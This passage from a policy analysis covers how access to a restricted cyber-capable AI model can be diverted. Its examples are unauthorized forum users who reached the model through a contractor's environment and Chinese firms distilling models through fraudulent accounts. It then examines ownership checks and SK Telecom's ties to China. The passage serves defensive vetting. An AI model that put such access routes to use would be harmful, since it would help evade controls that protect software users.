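Large organisations rarely do all their own work. A bank that joins a restricted-access programme may have an outside firm run its security, a subsidiary write its software and a reseller manage its cloud accounts. Each may need access to the model to do its job, and the developer may not have vetted any of them. The same problem arises within a corporate group, where a company with no ties to China can have a sister company with many.

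The best evidence that access spreads is a case involving Anthropic's own suppliers. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview. They gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. According to The Next Web, the group was interested in unreleased AI models and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the group guessed where to find the model using information from an earlier breach at Mercor, which supplies AI training data.

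Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to O'Brien (2026), in *China may have accessed Mythos*, the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered and ended the breach. That matches the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's article. If Anthropic first learned of the group from Bloomberg, as its statement seems to imply, it had failed to notice unauthorized people using its most sensitive model during the two weeks when the model had the fewest users.

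The harm appears to have been small. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays that the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. Nobody has connected its members to a foreign government. The episode shows that a capable intelligence service might have found a way in, but it doesn't establish Lindner's conclusion that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so.

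The developer's own contractors needed vetting. Better vetting of recipients wouldn't have prevented the episode, because no member of Glasswing was at fault. For recipients, the equivalent check is to ask who will hold the logins, including outside staff and sister companies, and to approve them by name. A check on the recipient's shareholders wouldn't identify any of them.

### Hackers break into the recipient

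An adversary state could gain a model's abilities without a recipient's cooperation by breaking into the recipient's network. It could take the flaw reports and exploits stored there, and might be able to use the model through the recipient's logins until someone noticed. It couldn't take the model itself, which stays on the host's servers. Microsoft (2026) observed in its yearly report on digital threats that attacks increasingly spread through trusted relationships with partners and suppliers, so one break-in can do damage far from where it started.

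SK Telecom suffered one of South Korea's worst breaches a year before it joined Glasswing. In April 2025 the carrier discovered that hackers had stolen the data its network uses to recognise customers' SIM cards. In its final findings that July, a team of officials and private experts led by South Korea's science ministry reported that it had found 33 types of malware on 28 servers, and that the hackers had taken 9.82 gigabytes of SIM data, covering about 26.96 million subscriber identity numbers. The first malware dated from August 2021, so the hackers had been inside its systems for more than three and a half years.

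The investigators put much of the blame on SK Telecom. The carrier had found malware on some of its servers in February 2022 but hadn't reported it to the authorities, though the law required it to. It had also stored some server passwords without encryption. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company about 134.8 billion won (about $97 million) in August 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom's Market Share Falls Below 40% After Hacking Incident* reports that 835,214 customers had already left by mid-July.

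Neither the investigators nor the regulator named the hackers. Security researchers had associated BPFDoor, the main type of malware in the breach, with Chinese hacking groups, but its source code had been public since 2022, so other attackers could have used it too. The breach is therefore weak evidence of Chinese hacking. Even if Chinese spies were responsible, the breach would not be evidence that SK Telecom was working with China.

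A vetting team could still reasonably have worried about the breach, because a recipient that overlooks intruders for years might also let them steal a list of unpatched flaws. But SK Telecom had by then had a year to make repairs under close supervision, and it had promised to spend 700 billion won on security over five years. No official has said publicly that the breach played a part in the request to cut the carrier off. If it did, "ties to China" described the problem poorly, and better security would have been a more fitting remedy than a search for Chinese shareholders.

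Checking a recipient's foreign ties does not protect against break-ins. For that, a developer has to examine the recipient's security, including its past breaches and how it handled them. The developer can also require the recipient to keep findings in a separate system and delete them once the flaws are patched.

### Outputs train a rival model

In distillation, developers ask a strong model (the teacher) many questions and train a weaker one (the student) on the answers. The student picks up some of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the original cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones.

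Even a small collection of a model's answers can be useful for training another model. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2024, researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

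American companies and officials describe activity on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) followed with a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation. The agencies named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

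US Commerce Department officials had already raised the matter with Chinese officials in July, at a meeting in Chengdu. According to a US official who knew of the talks, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting on cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

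The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. The US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since US officials were arguing for tighter controls and people close to Chinese developers would naturally want to credit the developers' skill. The number of exchanges can't settle the question because it measures only how much material the companies collected, not how much that material improved their models. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

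In all of these accusations, the companies allegedly got access under false pretences through ordinary commercial channels, not a restricted-access programme, and didn't need a recipient's help. A recipient would mainly be useful to them for getting answers about hacking. The public Claude models pass many hacking questions to a weaker model, so anyone who wanted to train a student model on the best answers would need an account without that filter.

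Ownership checks can help in the rare case where an AI developer owns part of the recipient or is one of its large customers. Otherwise the developer has to rely on monitoring, which is also difficult because a recipient that scans millions of lines of code sends a huge number of requests for legitimate reasons.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | What the adversary gains | Best public evidence | Value of an ownership check |
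|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient or insider works for the adversary | Use of the model while access lasts | Suspicion only, for restricted models | High for a front company, low for a lone insider |
| Recipient passes on flaws | Details of unpatched flaws | The 2012 MAPP expulsion and later suspicions | Fairly high, but it can miss legal duties |
| Access spreads | Use of the model by people nobody vetted | The unauthorised Mythos group | Low |
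| Hackers break in | Stored findings, perhaps logins | Breaches such as SK Telecom's, with no known theft of a model's findings | None |
| Outputs train a rival | Part of the model's skill, permanently | Anthropic's figures and the US advisory, both about public models | Low, unless an AI developer is an owner |

Ownership checks are most useful against the routes with the least public evidence. This difference in evidence may partly reflect what gets disclosed, since a company can count fraudulent accounts and publish the number, while a government that catches a front company may prefer to keep quiet. Still, it is a reason for a vetting team to be wary of spending all its effort on shareholders. A recipient with no foreign ties can still hire a careless contractor or leave its flaw reports on a badly protected server.

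An adversary also has to consider how slow and visible each route is. Buying a stake in a phone company takes months and leaves a trail of filings, whereas China's reporting rule already applies to companies that do business there. Stealing from a recipient requires no relationship with it. Once ownership checks become strict, an adversary state would probably rely more on routes they don't cover, but the checks would still have closed off the simplest one.

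Cutting off a recipient prevents only future use. This works well against an insider or a contractor with a borrowed login, but not against leaked findings or a student model that has finished its training. Officials who fear that a recipient will pass on findings therefore have more reason to check it before granting access or, if it already has access, to speed up patches for any vulnerabilities it has found.

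### Whether diversion still matters as Chinese models improve

Several Chinese developers release open models, whose weights anyone can download and run without vetting. As these models get better at finding software flaws, an adversary state has less need to go through a recipient of a restricted model. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in April, the software's maker patches it in June, and an open model becomes good enough to find it in October. A leak of the flaw in May, before the patch, would be dangerous. A leak in November would add almost nothing, because anyone could find the flaw with the open model, and only users who hadn't installed the patch would still be at risk.

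On this view, vetting protects a head start, and the longer the head start, the more vetting is worth. That is a good reason to relax the checks on older models, but a weaker one for the newest models, since each new generation has found many flaws that earlier models missed.

The head start still seemed considerable in 2026. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials were privately anxious about Mythos in August because they couldn't get it and feared that the United States might turn it into a weapon. If so, these officials didn't think that China had an equivalent or that anyone had diverted the original to them, though their intelligence services might know more than they do.

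The length of the head start also depends on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, which is disputed. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the US government and American developers were clamping down on the methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. If the government is right that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, a successful clampdown would widen it again, making a recipient's access more valuable to China and vetting more important. If people close to the Chinese developers are right, the gap will keep closing anyway, and the remaining time would be best spent patching flaws quickly by giving access to more defenders, including some whose foreign ties raise concerns.

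## Checking who owns a recipient

In an ownership check, a vetting team identifies a recipient's owners, looks them up on government lists, and applies a limit on how much of the recipient certain owners may hold. The team can do most of this from public records, and the check is the most direct way to expose a front company. The results are harder to act on, because most US lists don't prohibit a developer from selling access to a model, and the same company can pass one of the ownership limits in use and fail another.

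### The steps of the check

Suppose a company calling itself Harbour Networks applies for a restricted model. The vetting team would go through four steps:

1. Identify the legal entity. "Harbour Networks" may be a brand that a dozen companies share. The team needs the registered name, number and country of the company that will sign the contract, and of any other company whose staff will use the model.
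2. Trace the owners to the top. The team writes down each shareholder and its percentage, then does the same for every shareholder that is itself a company. It stops when it reaches people, governments, or companies in which nobody has a large stake.
3. Screen every name against the official lists. The US government's Consolidated Screening List is a free search tool that combines lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. The Pentagon publishes its list of Chinese military companies separately.
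4. Apply an ownership threshold. The team adds up the stakes of the owners that worry it and compares the total with a limit, usually 50%.

The second step tends to take the longest. In the United States and South Korea, investors in a listed company generally have to disclose a stake once it reaches 5%, so smaller stakes may not appear in any public record. A bank may hold shares in its own name for a client, and private companies in some countries don't have to publish their shareholders. The team can ask the applicant for a signed chart of its owners and has little reason to approve an applicant that refuses.

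Screening may miss a real match because a Chinese name can have several correct spellings in the Latin alphabet. Common names also produce matches with the wrong person. Registration numbers and addresses help to identify both errors.

### What the US lists forbid

The Commerce Department's Entity List contains foreign companies, institutes and people that the department believes act against American security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which Commerce often refuses. American companies can usually still buy from them.

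It may not even prevent the sale of access to an AI model. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that Commerce has historically not treated foreigners' remote use of software hosted on an American server as an export, provided the users can't download the software and don't receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. A recipient that sends questions to a hosted model seems to meet these conditions, although the government can still demand a licence for a particular model, as it did in June.

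The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defence law, contains companies that the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Its main legal effect is that the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with these companies since the end of June 2026. Private American companies may still sell to them. Some listings are in dispute. Alibaba is challenging its listing in a US court and calls it "arbitrary and capricious", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026).

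If Treasury puts a company on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, Americans must freeze any of the company's property that they hold and generally may not deal with it, including by selling it access to a model. Treasury also keeps lists with weaker effects. One, for companies in China's military industry, only bars Americans from investing in those companies' securities. Anyone vetting a company described as "under Treasury sanctions" therefore needs to find out which list it is on.

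Of these measures, only Treasury's full blocking sanctions clearly prohibit a developer from selling access to a hosted model. A developer can be stricter, and probably should be for a model that writes exploits. Companies are on the Entity List or the 1260H list because some part of the government found a security concern. A developer therefore has good reason to refuse a listed company access to such a model, even if the sale would be legal, unless the company can explain the listing.

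### Three thresholds at about 50%

A list is easy to evade if it applies only to the names on it, because a listed company can set up a subsidiary with a new name. Ownership thresholds deal with this by extending a restriction to companies that the listed company owns.

Treasury's 50 percent rule took its current form in 2014. Under it, Treasury treats a company as blocked, even if the company is on no list, when it is "owned in the aggregate, directly or indirectly, 50 percent or more" by people or companies under blocking sanctions. Separate stakes add up, so two blocked firms with 25% each are enough. The rule covers only ownership, so a blocked person who runs a company but owns 40% of its shares does not bring it under the rule. Treasury still advises caution with such companies because it may sanction them later.

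Commerce had no equivalent until 29 September 2025, when it issued the Affiliates Rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* explains that the rule brought export controls into line with Treasury's approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce office that runs export controls, applied the rule to any entity "at least 50 percent owned directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate" by companies on the Entity List. Owners on Commerce's Military End User List, or under certain Treasury sanctions, also counted, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). An exporter that knew a recipient had a listed owner but couldn't work out the size of the stake had to settle the question or apply for a licence.

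The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. Commerce suspended it for one year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China, and extended the suspension just before it ran out. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the rule is "further stayed until January 10, 2027". It has no effect in early December 2026, but will return in January unless Commerce acts again. Commerce has gone back to an older standard that treats a subsidiary as "legally distinct" from its parent. Its restrictions on listed parties generally reach only the listed parties themselves, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

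In September 2025, Anthropic set its own threshold, barring companies anywhere in the world that are "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". It already refused to serve customers in these regions, which include China, but Chinese companies could get around this by applying through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic argued that companies under the control of authoritarian states can face legal orders to share data or help intelligence services. The threshold is one case of a broader ban on companies whose ownership puts them under such control, so a smaller stake could also disqualify a company.

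A later update to the policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, clarified which people and businesses the regional restrictions cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

Anthropic's ownership rule differs from the government's in two ways. It depends on where the owners are headquartered, so an owner can count without being on any list. It also applies only when they own more than 50%, whereas the Treasury and Commerce rules apply at 50% or more. This matters for joint ventures, which two companies often split equally. If a blocked Chinese company and a German company each own half of a joint venture, Treasury's rule covers the venture but Anthropic's percentage test does not.

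### A chain of owners

The thresholds become harder to apply when one company owns another through a third. Take a hypothetical recipient called B:

- X, a listed firm, owns 60% of a company called A.
- A owns 45% of B.
- Y, a second listed firm, owns 10% of B.

There are two ways to add up the listed firms' share of B. The first is to multiply down the chain. X owns 60% of A, which owns 45% of B, so X's share of B is 0.60 × 0.45, or 27%. Adding Y's 10% gives 37%, which is well below the threshold.

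The second way is to check the threshold at each level. Listed firms own more than half of A, so A counts as listed too. All of A's 45% stake in B then counts, and Y's 10% brings the total to 55%, above the threshold.

Multiplication shows roughly how much of B's profit would reach X and Y. The level-by-level method better reflects the votes they control, because a majority owner of A can normally decide how A votes all of its shares in B. Votes matter more in vetting because the concern is that an owner could give B orders. Multiplication can badly understate that power. If X owned 60% of A and A owned 60% of B, X could choose the directors of both companies, but multiplication would give it only 36% of B.

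Treasury's guidance uses the second method, as did the Affiliates Rule. The Affiliates Rule also counted the stakes of unlisted companies that were "subject to license requirements or other restrictions based upon their ownership", such as A. Anthropic's threshold says "directly or indirectly" but gives no formula for adding up indirect stakes. If A is based in China, no formula is needed, because two Chinese companies directly own 55% of B. If A is based in Singapore, whether B meets the threshold depends on which method is used.

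| Rule | Assumption about X and Y | Listed or Chinese share of B | Does the rule cover B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | Both are under blocking sanctions | 55% | Yes |
| Affiliates Rule, if in force | Both are on the Entity List | 55% | Yes |
| Export rules during the suspension | Both are on the Entity List | Not relevant | Generally no, because B is not on the list |
| 1260H list | Both are on the list | Not relevant | No bar on private sales to B, or even to X |
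| Anthropic's percentage | Both are based in China, and so is A | 55% | Yes |
| Anthropic's percentage | Both are based in China, and A is in Singapore | 37% or 55% | Depends on the method |

The level-by-level method has its own weakness, because a small sale of shares can change the result completely. If X cut its stake in A from 60% to 49%, A would no longer count as listed, and none of A's shares in B would count either. The listed share of B would fall from 55% to 10%, although X would probably still have more influence over A than anyone else. Under multiplication, it would fall only from 37% to 32%.

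The result can also depend on which list each owner is on. Suppose X is under Treasury's blocking sanctions while Y is only on the Entity List. Treasury would count A's 45% but not Y's 10%, so its rule would not cover B. The Affiliates Rule would count both stakes, for a total of 55%, if it were in force and recognized the kind of sanctions X is under.

A developer can adopt the level-by-level method as its own policy without waiting for Commerce to decide what happens in January. It can also count owners from every list together and look more closely at any company in which such owners hold a large minority stake. The drawbacks are mostly extra work and some delay for applicants with complicated owners, which seem acceptable for a programme with a few hundred members.

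### The Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had sold AI services to companies that would have failed Anthropic's ownership test. Both developers confirmed that their customers included Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the 1260H list (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The sales were legal because US rules restricted particular companies and places, and Singapore was not one of those places.

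The press accounts describe general commercial services and don't mention a restricted cyber model. The case is still useful for vetting because a team that checked only a customer's location would have found nothing wrong. The team would have had to trace the owners to find the Chinese parents, and then decide what to do about a 1260H listing that didn't forbid the sale.

OpenAI defended its approach, saying that it blocks direct access from mainland China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its tools in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse, and that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". The month before, it had suspended users affiliated with Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and had told the US government. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) reports that Google pointed to its usage policies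 but admitted that geographical limits alone don't stop sophisticated users.

The Alibaba suspension can support either side. It suggests that OpenAI's monitoring works, since the company noticed a problem and acted on it. But the users may already have collected a lot by then, and a ban on Chinese-owned customers would have kept them from getting those accounts.

Anthropic has had trouble enforcing such a ban. The company told Congress in June that Alibaba had used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28 million exchanges with Claude, even though Anthropic's terms already excluded Alibaba and its subsidiaries. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times article, reports that Anthropic admitted the ban was hard to enforce and had begun closing workarounds the week before.

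An ownership rule can't exclude a customer that lies about its identity. This is a serious problem for a public service with millions of accounts, but much less so for a restricted-access programme, where the developer approves each organisation by name and can ask for documents. OpenAI's case for judging customers by their behaviour is also weaker for a restricted programme, because a single unpatched flaw can do harm before anyone notices a suspicious pattern of use. Such a programme therefore has more to gain from excluding organisations with doubtful owners at the start.

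Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced since then that it would stop selling to Chinese-owned companies outside China. EconoTimes reports that from 20 November OpenAI would screen third-party services that give their users direct access to its models. That should make it harder for a company to reach the models through a reseller that doesn't check its customers, but it isn't a rule about who owns the final customer.

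### Headquarters and ownership in the November 2026 chip rule

The US government also acted against Chinese companies' use of American technology through third countries, but it did so by restricting chips. A customer in Beijing can use an American chip in a Singapore data centre without the chip entering China. The Commerce Department's new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, treats large amounts of this remote use more like a shipment of the chips.

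The main test is where a company has its headquarters. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This test has no 50% threshold, and the customer doesn't have to be on any list.

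Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which has to cover direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in those countries. An exporter would almost certainly have to trace a customer's owners anyway to find its ultimate parent. But having a Chinese shareholder doesn't by itself trigger the licence requirement.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for significant computing power at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies with an American headquarters or parent.

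The headquarters test covers Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, even though it is outside China, because its ultimate parent is in China. A data centre that wanted to rent the subsidiary a thousand H100s would fall under the rule wherever the data centre was. The subsidiary could still pay to use OpenAI's hosted models, because the rule controls chips and doesn't set general conditions for selling access to a hosted model. The rule also removed an unused export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025.

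A headquarters test avoids some of the arithmetic in the example of A and B. It works well for an ordinary subsidiary with one obvious parent, but less well for a start-up headquartered in Singapore and jointly owned by several Chinese funds, since there may be no Chinese parent company. A percentage threshold can detect that start-up if the funds' stakes are added together. Vetting teams would benefit from using both tests, and the chip rule's due-diligence duty also supports this.

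The chip rule already seems to be having some effect. A week after it came into force, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that the rule, along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation, was delaying major Chinese releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

### Applying the tests to SK Telecom

SK Telecom's ownership is fairly easy to check because the company trades on stock exchanges in Seoul and New York and publishes its major shareholders. The largest is SK Inc., the South Korean holding company of the SK conglomerate, with about 30%. South Korea's National Pension Service, another large shareholder, has less than 10%, and investors in many countries own the rest. South Korean law generally limits foreigners to 49% of a carrier like SK Telecom, so Chinese shareholders could not ordinarily build a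 majority even if they acted together.

Based on its published shareholders, SK Telecom therefore passes all three thresholds. No Chinese or blocked company owns close to half of it, and SK Inc. does not count as Chinese or blocked. SK Telecom would also pass the chip rule's headquarters test, because it and SK Inc. both have their head offices in Seoul.

The reported Chinese stake was a small share of the carrier China Unicom that SK Telecom itself had once owned. Ownership thresholds cover only stakes in the recipient, so they miss any stake the recipient holds in another company, whatever its size. An American manufacturer that wholly owns a factory company in Shenzhen has a substantial tie to China, but its own shareholders may all be American.

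SK Telecom's case also shows how much a 50% threshold could miss. SK Inc. effectively controls the carrier with less than a third of its shares, because no other shareholder owns nearly as much. If a Chinese company bought all of SK Inc., it would gain that control but still hold only about 30% of SK Telecom. Neither Treasury's rule nor the Affiliates Rule would cover SK Telecom on that basis, even if the buyer were on the relevant list. Anthropic's percentage threshold wouldn't cover it either, though its broader wording about control probably would.

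Nothing like that has happened, and an ownership check on SK Telecom in May 2026 would almost certainly have given no reason to refuse it. So the officials probably didn't base their suspicion on the carrier's published shareholders.

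## Judging business, staff and legal ties that fall short of ownership

An adversary state can put pressure on a company without owning any of it. The company may earn much of its profit there, run a joint venture with a state firm, or have employees whom the local police can call in for questioning. Ownership thresholds don't cover such ties, so a vetting team has to judge how much pressure each one could produce and whether it would reach the people who use the model. SK Telecom has several such ties to China, including an investment much larger than the ones the press reported, but none that would obviously let China give it orders. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix have far more at stake in China, yet officials apparently objected only to SK Telecom and have never explained why.

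### Leverage and reach

A tie short of ownership matters if it gives an adversary state leverage, through threats or offers, over people who can reach the model or its findings. A company can do a lot of business in a country without giving the government there much leverage over those people. Suppose a German machine maker earns 30% of its revenue in China but keeps all its security engineers in Stuttgart. Chinese officials could threaten the company's sales, but the engineers would be affected only if the board gave in. Now suppose a small Canadian software firm sells nothing in China but employs two system administrators in Chengdu. Officials there could order either of them to copy a list of unpatched flaws. The Canadian firm is probably the more urgent problem, though it could fix this in an afternoon by removing the two administrators' access.

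| Tie | How an adversary state could use it | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture | Threaten the investment, or get at the recipient through the venture's staff | Who controls the venture, and whether it shares networks or software with the recipient |
| Revenue | Threaten to close the market | The share of profit at risk, and how much comes from state customers |
| Sister company | Put pressure on the parent through the sister's business | Whether the companies share computer systems or security staff |
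| Staff and offices | Order or threaten employees | What those employees can log in to |
| Suppliers | Use equipment or remote maintenance as a way in | Who updates and repairs the equipment, and from where |
| Legal duties | Demand help or information | Which companies and people the law covers, and what they hold |

Old ties deserve less weight than current ones. Shares that a company sold years ago no longer give anyone leverage over it, although managers may still know each other. Counting weak ties isn't very informative, because five sales offices without access to the model are less worrying than one administrator with access.

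A vetting team should also consider what the recipient would lose by helping an adversary state. SK Telecom has shares listed in New York and invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023 as part of a commercial partnership. If it passed Mythos findings to China, it would endanger its listing, its investment and its standing with its own government. These potential losses don't rule out betrayal, but the team should weigh them alongside the company's ties to China.

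### Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law

American officials often cite China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017, as a reason to distrust companies with a presence in China. Article 7 requires "any organisation or citizen" to "support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know of that work. It also promises state protection to those who help. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to request such help. Under Article 28, people who obstruct the agencies can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

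Lawyers disagree about how much the agencies can demand. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, gave the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a declaration by two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun. The lawyers argued that the words "in accordance with the law" limit Article 7, that Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the rights of companies, and that no Chinese law lets the government order equipment makers to plant back doors. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the wording of the statute matters little when a company has no independent court in which to resist the party and the state.

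They also disagree about where the law applies. The Zhong Lun lawyers said it did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law covers the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. It added that the law may also apply to Chinese citizens living abroad and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups, because the text sets no geographical limit.

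Clarke's argument seems the most useful for vetting because it focuses on what the Chinese state can enforce. Chinese police can act against a company registered in Beijing whether its owner is Chinese, Korean or American. They have no such power in Seoul, so China can punish a company there only through whatever the company has in China. China would probably put pressure on a Chinese citizen in Seoul through relatives at home or the risk of arrest on a visit, and it could do so with or without Article 7.

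Many democracies, including the United States, can also compel companies to help their intelligence agencies, but an American company can contest such an order before an independent judge. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law is therefore a good reason to keep a restricted model out of a recipient's Chinese offices, but not to exclude the whole recipient, since almost every large multinational has some office or subsidiary that the law covers.

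### The form for American defence contractors

The US government has assessed weak ties for decades. A company that wants to handle classified information has to complete Standard Form 328 (SF 328), the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests, so that officials can judge whether it is under foreign ownership, control or influence. Share ownership is only part of the form. Among other things, the company must disclose:

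- foreign holdings of 5% or more of its shares
- its own holdings of 10% or more in foreign companies
- directors and senior managers who are not US citizens, or who also work for foreign organisations
- contracts with foreigners and debts to them
- a single foreign source that provides 5% or more of its revenue or net income, or foreign sources that together provide 30%
- any other way in which foreigners could influence its management or operations

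When a company answers "yes" on the form, reviewers consider how sensitive the information is, whether the company has obeyed US security rules, and whether the foreign government concerned has a record of spying on the United States. They can still approve the company, with conditions.

An AI developer could use most of this list, but it would have to change what counts as foreign. The form was designed for American companies, so a Korean applicant would answer "yes" to nearly every question. It also makes no distinction between a Canadian shareholder and a Chinese one. If the developer replaced "foreign" with "from an adversary state", the same questions would distinguish a carrier with a tiny Chinese business from one that depends on China for a third of its profit.

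### Why phone companies attract suspicion

A phone company can see who calls whom and where each phone is, and it can copy its customers' traffic or send it by an unusual route. Most countries also require carriers to build in a way for the police to tap calls. A spy who gets into that system can learn whom the police are watching, which is especially useful to an intelligence agency that wants to know whether its own agents have been discovered.

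Chinese state hackers have shown that they value this access. In 2024 American officials disclosed that a group called Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American carriers, stolen call records, and copied some of the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. SK Telecom also had a long-running breach, though investigators never named the hackers.

SK Telecom needs a roaming agreement with at least one Chinese carrier for its customers to use their phones in Shanghai, and the state owns all the big ones. The company would have to disclose such a contract on a form like SF 328, but the contract can't be disqualifying, because American carriers have needed similar agreements.

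Equipment is more useful to check. A manufacturer may keep remote access to equipment it has sold so that it can make repairs, and it also sends the updates. This is why LG Uplus, which used Huawei equipment, was an obvious suspect. SK Telecom chose Samsung, Ericsson and Nokia to supply its 5G network in 2018.

A company's work in telecommunications is as much a reason to grant it access to a cyber-capable model as to refuse it. Carriers in different countries buy much of the same equipment, so a flaw that SK Telecom finds in its own network may well exist in an American one, which makes its findings valuable to spies. But carriers are under constant attack and badly need to find those flaws before attackers do, which is why Anthropic added communications companies to Project Glasswing.

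### Team Telecom and the FCC

In the United States, the FCC licenses telecom carriers and refers applications from companies with significant foreign ownership, generally 10% or more, to a committee known as Team Telecom. The attorney general chairs the committee, and the secretaries of defence and homeland security are its other members. An executive order of April 2020 gave the committee its present form and set deadlines of 120 days for a first review and another 90 if the case needs a closer look.

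Applicants answer standard questions about their owners, their relationships with foreign governments and companies, their finances, their record of obeying the law, and how their networks will operate. The committee can tell the FCC that it has no objection, recommend conditions, or recommend refusal. It can also review existing FCC licences.

The FCC refused an application from China Mobile in 2019. It revoked the authority of China Telecom's American subsidiary in 2021, and in 2022 did the same to China Unicom's subsidiary and to two smaller companies under Chinese state ownership, Pacific Networks and ComNet. Its reasons in the revocations were broadly the same:

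- The Chinese government controlled the companies through their parents and could make them comply with its demands without independent court oversight.
- Their place in American networks gave them opportunities to read, store, disrupt or misroute communications.
- They had not been open and reliable in their dealings with the US authorities.
- Conditions would not remove the danger, because the FCC could not trust the companies to keep to them.

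These decisions were based mainly on what the Chinese government could make the companies do, not on proof that they had already spied. A federal appeals court upheld the China Telecom revocation in 2022. An AI developer can reason in the same way and refuse an applicant without evidence of diversion. But the FCC could cite the companies' state ownership, their position in American networks and their record of poor candour, and it published its reasons so that the companies could challenge them. SK Telecom has no Chinese state owner, and nobody has published any reasons in its case.

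In April 2026 the FCC proposed to bar American carriers from interconnecting with China Unicom and other Chinese carriers, which means linking their networks to exchange traffic. Wired's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* reports that the FCC cited national security and that China Unicom warned of disruption to global communications. The proposal covered only American carriers, so SK Telecom would not have broken such a rule by connecting to China Unicom. But it suggests that American regulators had come to see even routine links with China Unicom as a risk less than two months before SK Telecom joined Glasswing.

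### SK Telecom's record in China

China Unicom is also SK Telecom's oldest partner in China. In 2004 the two companies formed a joint venture, UNISK, to provide wireless internet and mobile content there. It was one of the first such ventures between a Chinese carrier and a foreign company. In 2006 SK Telecom paid $1 billion for bonds of China Unicom's Hong Kong-listed unit. It later converted the bonds into about 6.6% of the unit's shares, which it sold back to China Unicom in 2009 for about $1.3 billion.

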